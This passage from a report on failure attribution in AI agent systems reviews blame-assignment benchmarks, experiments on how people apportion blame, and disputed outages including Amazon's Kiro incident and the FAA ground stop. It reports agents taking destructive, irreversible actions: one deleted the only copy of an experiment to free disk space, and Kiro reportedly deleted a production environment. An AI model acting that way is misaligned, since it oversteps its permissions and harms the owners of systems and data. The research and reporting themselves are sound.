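CHIEF settles some cases of this kind with a built-in rule. When a system gets stuck in a loop, CHIEF attributes the failure to the orchestrator if it kept issuing the same instruction despite repeated errors, and to the agent carrying out the work if the orchestrator had tried sensible alternatives. The rule is reasonable, but like a registered duty, it reflects a judgment about who should have done what. The parties to a dispute might not accept it if they first heard of it after the failure.

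### Long runs

Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 runs that were closer to the work agents do in practice: 1,851 terminal tasks, 565 software repairs and 102 analyses of biological data. The terminal and software runs averaged about 30 steps, the biological ones averaged 10, and the longest run had 200. People marked the first mistake in each run, if it had one.

Among runs that contained a first mistake, the agent went on to solve the task in only 30.5%. In 38.5% of these runs, the agent's written reasoning never acknowledged that anything had gone wrong, according to a language model that judged the reasoning.

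Recovery depended heavily on the kind of task. In software repairs, 76% of first mistakes went unnoticed in the agents' reasoning, but the agents still solved 72% of the tasks, apparently because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. In terminal tasks, the agents usually noticed something was wrong but recovered only 19% of the time. Within each group, agents that noticed a mistake recovered about as often as agents that didn't. This is some evidence for giving agents explicit errors, since feedback from the software seems to have helped more than the agents' own reflection, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

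The most visible mistakes were often consequences of earlier ones. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes, while errors of reasoning and planning made up 46% of first mistakes. An agent's next step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. Yet the last step looked correct in about 84% of the failed software and terminal runs, so an investigator who looked for something odd at the end of the log would often find nothing.

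Sometimes an investigator would not know there was a failure to look for. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. It then finished the task, and the benchmark scored the run as solved. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions across the runs, three-quarters of them irreversible. Human annotators labeled more than half of these actions as correct steps, presumably because they were judging progress on the task.

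They then gave 1,423 of the runs to six strong models, called judges, and asked them to find the first mistake in each run. The best judge found it in 26.8% of the failed software runs and 32.3% of the failed terminal runs. Judges did much better on the short biological runs, where the best score was 63.2%. On longer runs, judges often came close to the right step. GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 21.9% of failed software runs, but came within three steps in 48.7%.

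Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters that Rahman and colleagues trained for this task, did better. They trained it on runs in which people had marked every step as correct or incorrect. Because most steps are correct, the reward had to discourage the model from approving everything. Averaging the share of correct steps recognised and the share of wrong steps caught would have given a model that did so a score of 0.5. They multiplied the two shares instead, which gave it zero on that part of the reward.

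Rahman and colleagues report that Scout located first mistakes in terminal and software runs more accurately than the much larger judges, and that it could also locate them in the biological runs, a kind of task it had never seen in training. They also used Scout to choose the best of several attempts at the same task. This raised success on one terminal benchmark to 90.2%, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose. Choosing a good attempt is easier than explaining a bad one, so this result is only indirect evidence about attribution.

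### Benchmarks that give the answer away

Who&When Pro, a 2026 successor to Who&When, reduces the need for human judgment by planting the mistakes. It adds an instruction to an agent's prompt at one step to cause an error, then lets the run continue. DeFA did far better on these failures. It found the right step in 80.3% of a sample of 300 text runs and named the right agent in 85.4% of the 89 runs that counted towards the agent score.

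*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, October 2026) gives a reason to distrust such high scores. Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that looks at the words in one step at a time. It cannot compare steps, so it cannot detect that an agent has declared a book ready to place after an earlier step failed to find it. Two of the Who&When Pro systems record the agents' reasoning. From that reasoning alone, the classifier still found 100% of the planted mistakes in ALFAgent, a text-game agent, and 95% in the other system. GPT-4.1, which read whole runs, found 58.8% in ALFAgent.

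Planting the mistakes also left a second clue in ALFAgent's logs. In 310 of 311 runs, the written reasoning stopped at the faulty step. Judges that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, but lost 31 to 99 points when they added plausible reasoning to the later steps. Judges they had not trained on the labels lost at most 9 points.

Xu and Gao acknowledge that the classifier may be detecting plainly worded mistakes that a careful reader would also spot, rather than signs that the mistakes were planted. Either way, a high score on these runs is weak evidence that a judge can trace a natural failure through a log. Their results on AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes planted and natural failures, support this. A classifier that saw only the current step tied with GPT-4.1 overall, at 50.3%. It scored 65.7% on planted failures, compared with 48.1% for GPT-4.1, but 20.0% on natural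 ones, compared with 54.5%.

The scoring method can also mislead. Aegis, a benchmark unrelated to the gateway of that name, tests whether a model can identify every faulty agent in a conversation. On a common measure that gives partial credit, blaming every agent scored 49.2%, almost as high as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When only the exact set of faulty agents counted, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%. The stricter measure is more relevant in a dispute, because each wrongly blamed agent may belong to a company that then has to defend itself.

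The audit matters for any method that learns from a benchmark's labels. Zheng and colleagues trained simple probes on the internal activity of small models processing Who&When logs. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the probe found the faulty step in 47.6% of short logs, while prompting the model found it in 14.3% at best. They conclude that models encode more about a failure than their answers show. That may be true, but a probe can also learn what a labelled step typically looks like. Scout could have a similar problem, though its training failures arose naturally and it worked on a new kind of task.

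### Failures with no faulty action

All these benchmarks require a single faulty step as the answer, but some failures have no such step. Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of failed runs, where several weak decisions added up to the failure.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied a different group of failures, in which the agent fails by not acting. Their agents served simulated customers of an airline and a shop, and succeeded if the database ended up in the right state. To find the decisive step, the researchers checked after each change the agent made whether the correct actions for the task could still produce the right result, and chose the first change after which they could not.

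Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had such a step. In the rest, the agent had typically stopped or handed the customer to a human while the task was still possible. On the same airline tasks, the share ranged from 0% with one model to 35.3% with another, and it reached 87.4% in a telecoms benchmark.

A benchmark still needs a label for these omissions, and by convention it goes on the point where the agent gave up, usually near the end. On three sets of runs dominated by omissions, a rule that always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, better than every method the researchers tested. They therefore propose reporting a method's lift:

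L = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best fixed-position rule

Methods for finding the faulty step in Who&When logs have improved since 2025 when compared with a fixed rule that always names the same step. On the short logs, always naming the first step is right 15.9% of the time, while CHIEF is right 52.0% of the time, about 36 points higher. On the long logs, always naming the last step is right about 12% of the time, and CHIEF scores about 17 points higher. In 2025, the best of the three GPT-4o methods scored 8.8% on the long logs, below the fixed rule, and a combination of two of them scored 12.3%, about level with it.

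LLM judges also did badly on omissions because they defined the decisive step differently from the labels. GPT-4o tended to name an early cause when the label marked the later step where the agent gave up. When Naagarajan and Streif told another model, Mistral-Small-24B, to treat the point of giving up as decisive, its accuracy on one set rose from 41% to 85%. Parties who want to use a judge should therefore agree beforehand on what counts as a decisive step, as they would with registered duties.

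Better logging can help only partly with omissions, because a log can show that an agent did nothing, but not that it should have acted, unless a duty to act was registered.

### Relying on a judge in a dispute

With the complete TraceElephant logs, the model still named the wrong agent in about a third of failures and the wrong step in about 70%. A vendor improving its product can tolerate such errors because they partly cancel out over many runs, but this doesn't help a customer investigating a single outage. Zhang and colleagues found that all three of their methods correctly identified the Magentic-One agent most often at fault, although the methods performed poorly on individual runs.

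For a single failure, a judge is more useful for finding where to start reading the log than for identifying the faulty step. The steps that DeFA shortlisted included the labelled one in 83.2% of Who&When logs, but its final choice was right in only 52.7%. If the log contains the necessary inputs, an investigator could check the shortlisted steps against it and reject the judge's final choice.

Customers and vendors could disagree about which model should judge a run. When Rahman and colleagues asked models only whether a software run had failed, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failures, but about two in five of the runs it flagged had no mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two-thirds of the failures. A customer would therefore have good reason to prefer GPT-5.5 as the judge, and a vendor to prefer Claude.

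A more accurate judge would still leave some parties out, because these benchmarks label only the part of the agent system that went wrong and the step where it happened. They have no label for an engineer who lent out an administrator's login, or for a company that never wrote a rule about deletions.

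## Experiments on whether people agree about blame

Researchers score an automatic judge against labels that people wrote, so the scores mean little if other people would have labelled different steps. The problem is more serious in a dispute, where an engineer, a customer and a vendor could read the same complete log and still blame different parties.

### Three experts with the same logs

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests how far experts agree on which steps cause a failure. Its benchmark, MP-Bench, uses 289 logs of agent teams working on general assistant tasks. The researchers hired three experts, each with at least five years of experience in AI, who had passed a technical interview and a trial on sample logs. The experts independently read every log, which took about 346 hours in total. They marked each step that helped cause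 the failure, explained what was wrong with it, and described what the agent should have done instead. They could mark several steps in one log, and the researchers deliberately gave them no guidance on what a good run should look like.

All three experts marked only 16.2% of the steps that at least one of them marked. Two experts marked another 27.8%, and just one marked the other 56.1%. Disagreement between two experts reached about 60%.

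In the paper's example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code. The first would place the failure at the point where the agents skip the search, and the second would look for a later fault in how they carried out the plan. A more detailed log would not help them agree, because they already agree about what happened and differ over what should have happened. In the billing case, an investigator who expects an agent to check that a database is responding before trusting its answer would mark the first worker's diagnosis as the mistake. Another who expects tools to report their own timeouts might excuse the diagnosis and mark only the deletion.

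The 60% figure appears to be a share of the steps that at least one expert marked, not a share of failures, since the breakdown above implies that an average pair disagreed on about 56% of those steps. It leaves out the steps that nobody marked. If the experts had marked five different steps between them in a run of 33, an average pair would have disagreed about roughly three steps and agreed about the other 30. The breakdown also implies that when one expert marked a step, at least one of the other two had marked it about 65% of the time. That is more agreement than a reader might expect from the 60% figure, but a company that hired a single expert would still get many findings that neither of the others would have made.

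To address this disagreement, In and colleagues rank the steps by how many experts marked them and keep the experts' reasons. A developer can start repairs at the top of the list. In a dispute, the reasons may be more useful than the ranking because they show which expectations the parties don't share. Consulting language models would not remove the disagreement, since different models disagreed with each other considerably more than repeated runs of the same model did.

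### Agreement with a written definition

Annotators for two other benchmarks agreed more often. They used a written definition to look for a single step in each run. Chen and colleagues asked annotators for TraceElephant to find the point of no return, and Rahman and colleagues asked those for TRAVERSE to find the first unsound decision.

Both teams reported statistics that correct for lucky agreement. Suppose two annotators each say that 70 out of 100 runs contain a mistake. Even if they chose those runs at random, they would agree on about 58 of the 100. Cohen's kappa measures how far they got beyond that:

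κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which they agreed and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If they agreed on 90 runs, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.58) / 0.42, or about 0.76. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job but also works with more than two annotators and with missing labels:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

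Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. If annotators blamed four agents equally often, they would disagree 75% of the time by chance. If they actually disagreed 21% of the time, alpha would be 1 − 0.21/0.75, or 0.72.

| Benchmark | Annotators | Question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceElephant | 3 | Which agent was responsible? | α = 0.72 |
| TraceElephant | 3 | Which step was decisive? | α = 0.64 |
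| TRAVERSE | 2 | Did the run contain a mistake? | κ = 0.77 |
| TRAVERSE | 2 | Which step was the first mistake? | κ = 0.73 |
| MP-Bench | 3 | Which steps helped to cause the failure? | Pairs disagreed on up to about 60% of marked steps |

If the calculations treated steps as plain categories, two annotators chose different decisive steps at most 36% of the time in TraceElephant and at most 27% in TRAVERSE. When Rahman and colleagues had two language models classify the mistakes that people had found, their labels agreed fairly well across ten broad families (κ = 0.66) but poorly across 88 specific types (κ = 0.30).

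The comparison suggests that a shared standard may matter as much as the log. TraceElephant and MP-Bench both took runs from Magentic-One and Captain-Agent, using the same two collections of questions, so the tasks probably don't explain much of the difference. (A fifth of TraceElephant's failures were software repairs.)

But the comparison can't prove it, because too much else varied. The experts who labelled MP-Bench could mark as many steps as they liked, so they had more chances to differ. Nobody reported a kappa or alpha for them, and a raw disagreement rate among marked steps is a harsher measure than either. TraceElephant's annotators also had the agents' full inputs and configuration. TraceElephant describes dividing the runs evenly among its three annotators before the first round, so it is unclear how many runs more than one of them labelled.

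A proper test would give similar people the same logs and show the written definition to a random half of them. Naagarajan and Streif ran a small version of this test with a language model, and its accuracy roughly doubled when they gave it their definition.

Even if a definition leads people to agree on who is to blame, their answer may not be fair. Two groups using different definitions could each be unanimous and blame different parties, much as Audita's verdicts changed with the standard of duty.

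### What people conclude from a full account

Assigning blame is a broader task than finding a faulty step, and members of the public may one day do it on a jury. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), participants read a short story in which a user asks an AI system to make money and it hacks bank accounts to do so. The story spelled out what each party did, leaving no gaps in the evidence for participants to disagree about. Participants then rated each party's blame from 0 to 100.

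In the first study, 50 people gave the AI an average rating of 78.4 and the user 45.0. They disagreed a lot, especially about the user, whose ratings had a standard deviation of 34.9. Ratings spread evenly across the whole scale would have had a standard deviation of only about 29.

The effect size, d_z, was 0.66, which is the average gap between a person's two ratings divided by the standard deviation of those gaps. Everyone had read the same facts, but if the gaps followed a bell curve, about three in four people blamed the AI more than the user, and one in four blamed the user more.

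The second study, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself.

| Who decided what | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user | Effect size (d_z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and told the AI to hack accounts | 47.4 | 86.7 | 0.96 |
| The user chose the goal and the AI chose to hack accounts | 73.7 | 49.7 | 0.48 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 73.2 | 49.4 | 0.44 |

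The user's average blame fell by 37 points when the AI chose the method, but hardly changed when the AI also chose the goal. The billing case resembles the middle row, since the engineer asked for a repair and the second worker chose to delete the environment. This is a good reason to log the exact wording of a request, because a paraphrase such as "Engineer requested rebuild of billing environment" would make the case look more like the top row.

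Later studies in the series changed which parties appeared in the story. When Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer, participants rated the developer as a strong cause of the harm and lowered their causal ratings of the user, but not of the AI. When the story split the AI into a language model and an agentic tool, participants considered the tool more of a cause than the model. The way an account divides up the parties can therefore affect how people assign responsibility. The same may be true of a log, which would give a vendor and a customer reason to argue about its fields before anything went wrong.

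### Whether explanations move blame

Some scholars argue that it will be easier to hold the right people responsible if machines explain their decisions. Without an explanation, people may blame the wrong person. *Blaming yourself, your partner, or an unexpected event* (Hsiung, León and colleagues, 2023) cites a hospital where nurses accused co-workers of disturbing a delivery robot when it behaved inexplicably.

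Kim and Hinds (2006) studied how a robot's autonomy and transparency affect blame in *Who Should I Blame?*. According to the summary of early findings in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), people blamed machines more when the machines were more autonomous, and blamed users less when the machines explained their mistakes. Such an explanation might clear a user who was not at fault, but it could equally protect a careless one.

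Lima and colleagues then ran three larger experiments of their own. In the first, 209 people read about a company whose AI system rejected a job applicant. The system gave no reason, said the applicant lacked experience, or said it had rejected her because she was a woman. Participants rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the AI, its developer and the company each deserved.

The ordinary explanation did not change blame for the developer, the company or the AI. The sexist explanation raised blame for the developer and the company but not for the AI. The type of explanation accounted for 17% of the variation in blame for the developer, 8% for the company and a statistically insignificant 1% for the AI. These figures are partial eta squared, which leaves out variation due to other factors.

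The other two experiments, with 406 and 538 people, were about a hospital whose AI system gave an emergency patient low priority. The patient either received treatment after a long wait or died. Across all three experiments, an ordinary explanation did not change how much participants blamed anyone. Discriminatory explanations mainly raised blame for the developer, and a patient's death mainly raised blame for the hospital.

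People's judgments changed when the explanation revealed something wrong, not merely because there was one. A one-sentence explanation is a weak substitute for a log, but by analogy, a log entry that reads "approver: none" might change how people assign blame in the billing case, while a thousand routine entries might not. Lima and colleagues also warn that developers control what an explanation shows and could use it to deflect blame. A company that chooses its own log fields could do the same.

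Much of the disagreement about the AI was over whether a machine can deserve blame, which logs cannot settle, and had little to do with the facts of the story. People who accepted that a machine can be blamed gave the AI blame ratings about three points higher on the seven-point scale than people who rejected the idea. A statistical model that included these views explained 44% of the variation in blame for the AI, compared with 3% for a model without them. The researchers inferred the views from the reasons participants gave for their ratings, so the link is partly circular.

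Logs could help more by showing what each party knew. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, told 513 people about "Jarvis", who used a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. In some versions people were harmed, and in others a rainy season prevented the harm. Whether Jarvis knew accounted for 18.9% of the variation in how wrong people thought the action was. Whether anyone was harmed accounted for 1.8%, and whether Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot for 0.1%. When harm occurred, people blamed the robot less than the employee or the company.

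This is another reason to log each agent's inputs, since people would probably judge the deletion more harshly if the second worker had received the rule about approval. They might still disagree about whether an AI system can "know" a rule.

### The nearest human

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology.

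One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the water level in a crucial tank. The automated system received that information, while the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. The plant's managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters that set off the accident.

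An action log could have made the operators look worse. It would have accurately shown that they shut off the pumps, but it might have included nothing about the missing display or the neglected filters. A record of what the operators could see would have helped explain their decision. The engineer in the billing case is in a similar position, because a log of commands and logins would include the engineer's name but not the names of the people who built the faulty database tool.

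Elish's evidence comes from a few well-known accidents, so it shows that people can blame the nearest human but not how often they do. Experiments suggest that this is far from automatic, and that people place a large share of the blame on a robot when it is autonomous. In one experiment with 164 people, described in a release from NC State, participants usually blamed the human when the human was operating the robot, but usually blamed the robot when they were told that it was autonomous and the human was only monitoring it. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) summarises research by the same team more cautiously, reporting that people blamed an autonomous robot almost as much as its human counterpart.

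Carro and Lagnado found a bias in the other direction when they swapped the roles in their story. Participants consistently judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI had been in the same role, even when their decisions or actions were the same. If an engineer and a monitoring agent both failed to stop a deletion, people might therefore hold the engineer more responsible.

Their experiment with the developer is the best evidence here that a fuller record could protect the nearest human from blame, since participants saw the user as less of a cause once the story included someone further back. A delegation chain that stops at the engineer's login would not offer this protection, so the log would also need to show who built the tool, who configured the agent and who set its permissions. It is unclear whether people would react to those entries in a long log as they did to a named developer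 in a short story.

Blame may also depend on who the nearest human is. Stedtler and Leventi argue on philosophical grounds, without an experiment, that faulty robots could lead people to expect certain social groups to make up for the errors, and to blame members of already disadvantaged groups disproportionately if they don't. They also review research on hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once it is known. Someone who reads the billing log after the outage may think lending the agent an administrator's login was obviously reckless, even if engineers at the company did it every day. Rahman and colleagues try to prevent this bias by having annotators judge a step only on what the agent knew at the time, and investigators could apply the same rule to people.

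In some of the research that Stedtler and Leventi review, people revised their blame when they received new evidence, but biases could return when they felt less need to justify their judgments, as when judging outsiders. A log may therefore help more if people who assign blame have to cite the entries that support their judgments.

### People with something to lose

None of the participants in these vignette studies would have to pay for the damage. Carro and Lagnado gave each participant £0.75, whoever they blamed. The experts who labelled MP-Bench also had no client to defend. The disagreements in both groups are evidence of how much people differ even without a conflict of interest, but they can't show how much a conflict of interest would add.

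Having a personal stake in an outcome probably affects how people assign blame. Hsiung and colleagues describe a computer game in which a person and a machine steered a ball together. Players blamed the machine when they lost and took the credit when they won. Lima and colleagues cite research on economic games in which people were more willing to punish someone who had harmed them than someone they had seen harm others. A customer who lost a day's billing may therefore judge the vendor more severely than a study participant who reads about the outage.

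However, people involved in a failure do not always blame others. Hsiung and colleagues had 55 people carry a weighted box along a path with a human partner, and afterwards asked them about a poor result. The researchers expected participants to blame their partners, but those who had experienced nothing unusual tended to blame themselves. Those who had experienced a surprising event showed no clear tendency to blame any one of themselves, their partner or the event. The study was small, and admitting fault for a badly carried box has much milder consequences than admitting fault for an outage.

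Vignettes also tell participants what happened, which removes any argument about whether the record can be trusted. In a real dispute, either side may also misstate what it believes. A vendor might privately accept that its agent was at fault but deny it to discourage other claims, or it might pay a small claim it thinks is unfounded because a lawsuit would cost more. Ratings on a scale can't reveal either behaviour.

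Discussion is also likely to work differently among vendors, because a vendor that changed its mind might have to pay for the outage. Chen and colleagues' annotators had no such stake. They talked through their uncertain cases until all three agreed, which produced unanimous labels for all 220 failures.

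## Outages whose cause was disputed

Amazon, CrowdStrike and the contractor that runs the US air traffic control network all had money or a reputation at stake when their systems failed, and all argued publicly about who was to blame. A good log would have settled some of the disputed points.

### Amazon and the Kiro agent

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour interruption at the company's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), in mid-December 2025. Four unnamed people told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make changes, and that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Several employees said this was the second recent disruption involving the company's AI tools, and a senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". GeekWire, a technology news site, covered both the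 report and Amazon's response.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error" and that somebody had misconfigured a role, which in AWS is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. It said the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. Amazon also said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change, and it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

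Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes Amazon calling the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence". Amazon also said that Kiro requests authorisation by default before taking any action, but that the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected".

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in its statement that Kiro deleted anything, and what the newspaper's sources described is consistent with a role whose permissions were too broad. The outage may well have required both a destructive choice by the agent and permissions that allowed it.

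| Question | The newspaper's sources | Amazon | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What issued the command? | Kiro | AI tools were involved by coincidence | The command the agent proposed and the one the software ran |
| Under which permissions? | Engineers let the agent make changes | A role broader than expected | The role's permissions at that moment, and who last changed them |
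| Who approved it? | The agent worked without human intervention | Kiro asks for authorisation by default | The approval entry, with the text the approver saw |
| Was there a second event? | Yes | Not in AWS | A dated list of incidents, with the systems and tools involved |
| How large was the outage? | 13 hours | One service in one region | Start and end times, and the number of failed requests |

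The approval entry would be especially useful because Amazon's explanation is incomplete. If Kiro asks before every action, a role with too many permissions doesn't explain why the deletion went ahead. Somebody may have approved it by reflex, which would suggest a careless engineer; approved a vaguer description of it, which would suggest a badly designed prompt; or turned the requests off, which would raise the question of who allowed that setting in production.

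The dispute over the second event was partly about where it happened. The Financial Times reported that Amazon had admitted there was another incident but said it did not involve a "customer-facing AWS service". After Amazon's denial, a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS. Both sides apparently accepted that something had happened, and a dated incident list would have shown which division it belonged to.

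A log would be much less help in deciding between "AI error" and "user error". Amazon says any tool could have caused the outage, and an engineer with that role could also have deleted the environment manually. Critics of the agent are more concerned with how likely the deletion was. An engineer with the same permissions might almost never choose to delete everything to fix a fault, while an agent might do so fairly often. The log of a single run can't show how often each would do it. Amazon could test this by giving the same task and role to Kiro and to a group of engineers, in a copy of the environment, and counting the deletions.

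Even if Kiro deleted the environment in one run out of ten and no engineer ever did, Amazon could still say that whoever set up the role should have allowed for the risk, much as some developers blamed users for the bad settings that SPEX exposed. The safeguard Amazon announced, mandatory peer review for production access, would make sense under either explanation.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Amazon builds and sells Kiro, employs the engineers and holds the logs, and its statement contains no command, approval record or timeline. The newspaper's sources were anonymous. Corey Quinn (2026), an AWS cost consultant and frequent critic of the company, gives more technical detail in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*. He writes that Kiro used CloudFormation, an AWS tool for setting up infrastructure, to tear down and replace a production environment, but he doesn't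 say how he learned this. He also objects to the phrase "one of 39 regions", because Cost Explorer went down for the whole of AWS's separate mainland China section.

### Advice from an outdated wiki

Three weeks after its first rebuttal, Amazon published a second, disputing a Financial Times report suggesting that AI-written code had caused several outages on its retail site. Amazon said the newspaper had since corrected some of its claims. It also said that several unrelated incidents had occurred in one week and that only one involved an AI tool. According to Amazon, an engineer in that incident had followed inaccurate advice that the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki, and none of the incidents involved AI-written code or AWS.

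Amazon nevertheless described the cause of that incident as "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its own account. The engineer would presumably not have made the mistake with better advice, so the advice was a but-for cause. Amazon could reply that the engineer might have made the same mistake after reading the wiki directly. It could also argue that the main fault lay with the systems that let one person's error spread so far, which Amazon blamed in its statement, but that would not make the AI tool's advice irrelevant.

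An ordinary action log could have missed the AI tool. If the engineer typed the damaging command, the log would show the engineer's name and no agent tool call. An investigator would need the text of the advice, the documents the tool had used, and a link from the advice to the command to trace the failure back to the wiki. Companies that log only what their agents do will miss failures in which a person carries out an AI tool's suggestion.

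### What "AI caused it" can mean

In the Kiro case, the claim was that an agent had acted. In the retail case, the Financial Times suggested that AI had written faulty code, while Amazon acknowledged only that an AI tool had given bad advice. People describe all three as "AI caused it", but each claim requires different evidence.

| Meaning | Example | Record needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent acted | Kiro deletes an environment | The agent's tool calls |
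| AI wrote the code | The newspaper's account of the retail outages | A note of which tool wrote each change |
| AI prompted a change that people made | An engineer follows advice drawn from an old wiki | A link from the change to the advice or finding behind it |

The distinction became important in November 2026, when several large American systems failed within days of each other. Microsoft 365 went down on Thursday 12 November. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, halted departures nationwide. JPMorgan Chase was disrupted for hours the following Monday, and an internal communications system at the National Security Agency (NSA) failed that week.

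That Monday evening, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested on Fox News that AI was responsible. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* that Mullin was relying on a contact in the technology industry whom he would not name. The contact theorized that programs that write and repair code could overwhelm older systems. But in the same interview Mullin called the incidents "all individually unrelated" and said he was 98% certain there had been no cyberattack.

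None of the three organisations Lichtenberg covers blamed AI. The FAA reported a flood of data on its network. Chase blamed a software bug, and an FBI official traced the disruption to software the bank had released that Monday. Microsoft blamed an undetected bug from July, combined with higher traffic and reduced server capacity, and said AI agents were not involved. That denial covers only the first meaning in the table, because AI could still have helped to write the July update. Microsoft's *Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2026) was provisional, with a final version due within five business days of the outage's full resolution.

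Within two days, a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner offered another explanation for some of the failures, linking the NSA and bank outages to botched security patches, according to Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*. AI models had been finding security flaws quickly, and companies were hurrying to fix them before attackers could use similar models to exploit them. Bank of America had assigned 3,000 of its own staff and hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. Forlini also cites a Washington Sun report that bank chief executives and the NSA had told Congress that AI-driven patches had caused the disruptions.

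This fits what Chase and the FBI official said if Monday's software release contained one of these patches. The evidence is thin, consisting mostly of second-hand accounts of what banks and the NSA told Congress. Forlini points out that nobody knows what the AI tools had reported to the people who installed the patches. A tool might have overrated the severity of a flaw, or managers might have approved a large batch of changes without testing them. To tell these apart, an investigator would need the original finding, its severity rating, the test results and the name of the approver.

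The patching explanation quickly became "AI caused it" in the third sense. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes people installing too many updates at once, but someone who read only the headline could easily imagine an AI system breaking into a bank. The same usage would make AI the cause of a traffic jam if an AI tool found a crack in a bridge and engineers closed the bridge to repair it.

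Some experts doubted that AI had much to do with the outages. In *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026), Liz Fong-Jones of Honeycomb, which makes monitoring software, said they were cascading failures of a kind that had existed for decades. The cluster may also have been partly chance. Users sent the outage tracker Downdetector nearly 6 million problem reports that week, the most in a year. But the preceding 30 days had included only three major outages, compared with a typical five.

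Later statements did not support Mullin's suggestion that AI systems had changed the code themselves. On 23 November the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, predicted that ageing systems and AI-driven upgrades would cause more outages (Betz, 2026, *US intel chief warns of 'bumps in the road' amid tech upgrades*). The investigation into the flight disruption focused on routers.

### The grounded flights and the contractor's logs

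The flight disruption led to an unusually direct argument about who could see the logs, although no official account of it mentions an agent. L3Harris, a contractor, owns and manages the FAA's telecommunications network. On 13 November, one of its technicians was installing a device in El Dorado, Arkansas, after a failed attempt in October. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the network then received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. This destabilised older equipment and disrupted 17 of the FAA's 22 en route control centres. Departures did not resume until 8:15 that evening.

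The companies and officials gave different explanations:

- L3Harris (2026) blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent switch from copper to fibre had made worse. It asked the router's manufacturer for a software change.
- Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which made the new device, told Burke (2026), for *L3Harris Technologies*, that the device "performed exactly as it was configured and did not fail". It also said that it was not the manufacturer L3Harris had asked for new software. In Burke's earlier interview, *CEO Antonio Neri Says HPE Circuit To Packet Device Worked ‘As Configured’* (2026), HPE's chief executive said that the device wasn't a router, and that someone had switched on a feature it didn't need.
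- FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford blamed a "bad installation". ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) adds his explanation that a fault in the main fibre line had kept the router from configuring itself properly.
- Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed L3Harris for the configuration and for poor monitoring. Under questioning, he also admitted that the FAA's oversight had been inadequate, as ABC News reported in *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026).

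Most of these explanations could be true together. An unnecessary feature could have started the flood, an older router could have handled it badly, and better monitoring could have stopped it sooner. Bedford told Congress that three elements had combined and exposed a "design flaw". Both companies emphasised factors other than their own work, but Bedford had already taken full responsibility as head of the FAA.

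On 2 December Duffy told a Senate subcommittee, "I can't get the logs because they own it." L3Harris replied that it had given the FAA full access to all the logs, which the agency had been reviewing at the company's headquarters since 14 November. BNN Bloomberg's *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* (2026) reports both statements. Both may be accurate, since the FAA could have read the logs at L3Harris's headquarters without having a copy to analyse independently. The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* (2026) reports that the FAA had also been unable to interview the technician, so it could not easily fill gaps in the logs with testimony.

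Duffy then asked the department's inspector general to investigate whether L3Harris had broken its contract or misrepresented facts. The argument over access might have been avoided if the contract had required L3Harris to send the FAA a copy of the network logs as they were written, or within a fixed time after any outage. A company that uses a vendor's hosted agent has the same problem if the vendor keeps the only complete trace.

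### Replit and a deleted database

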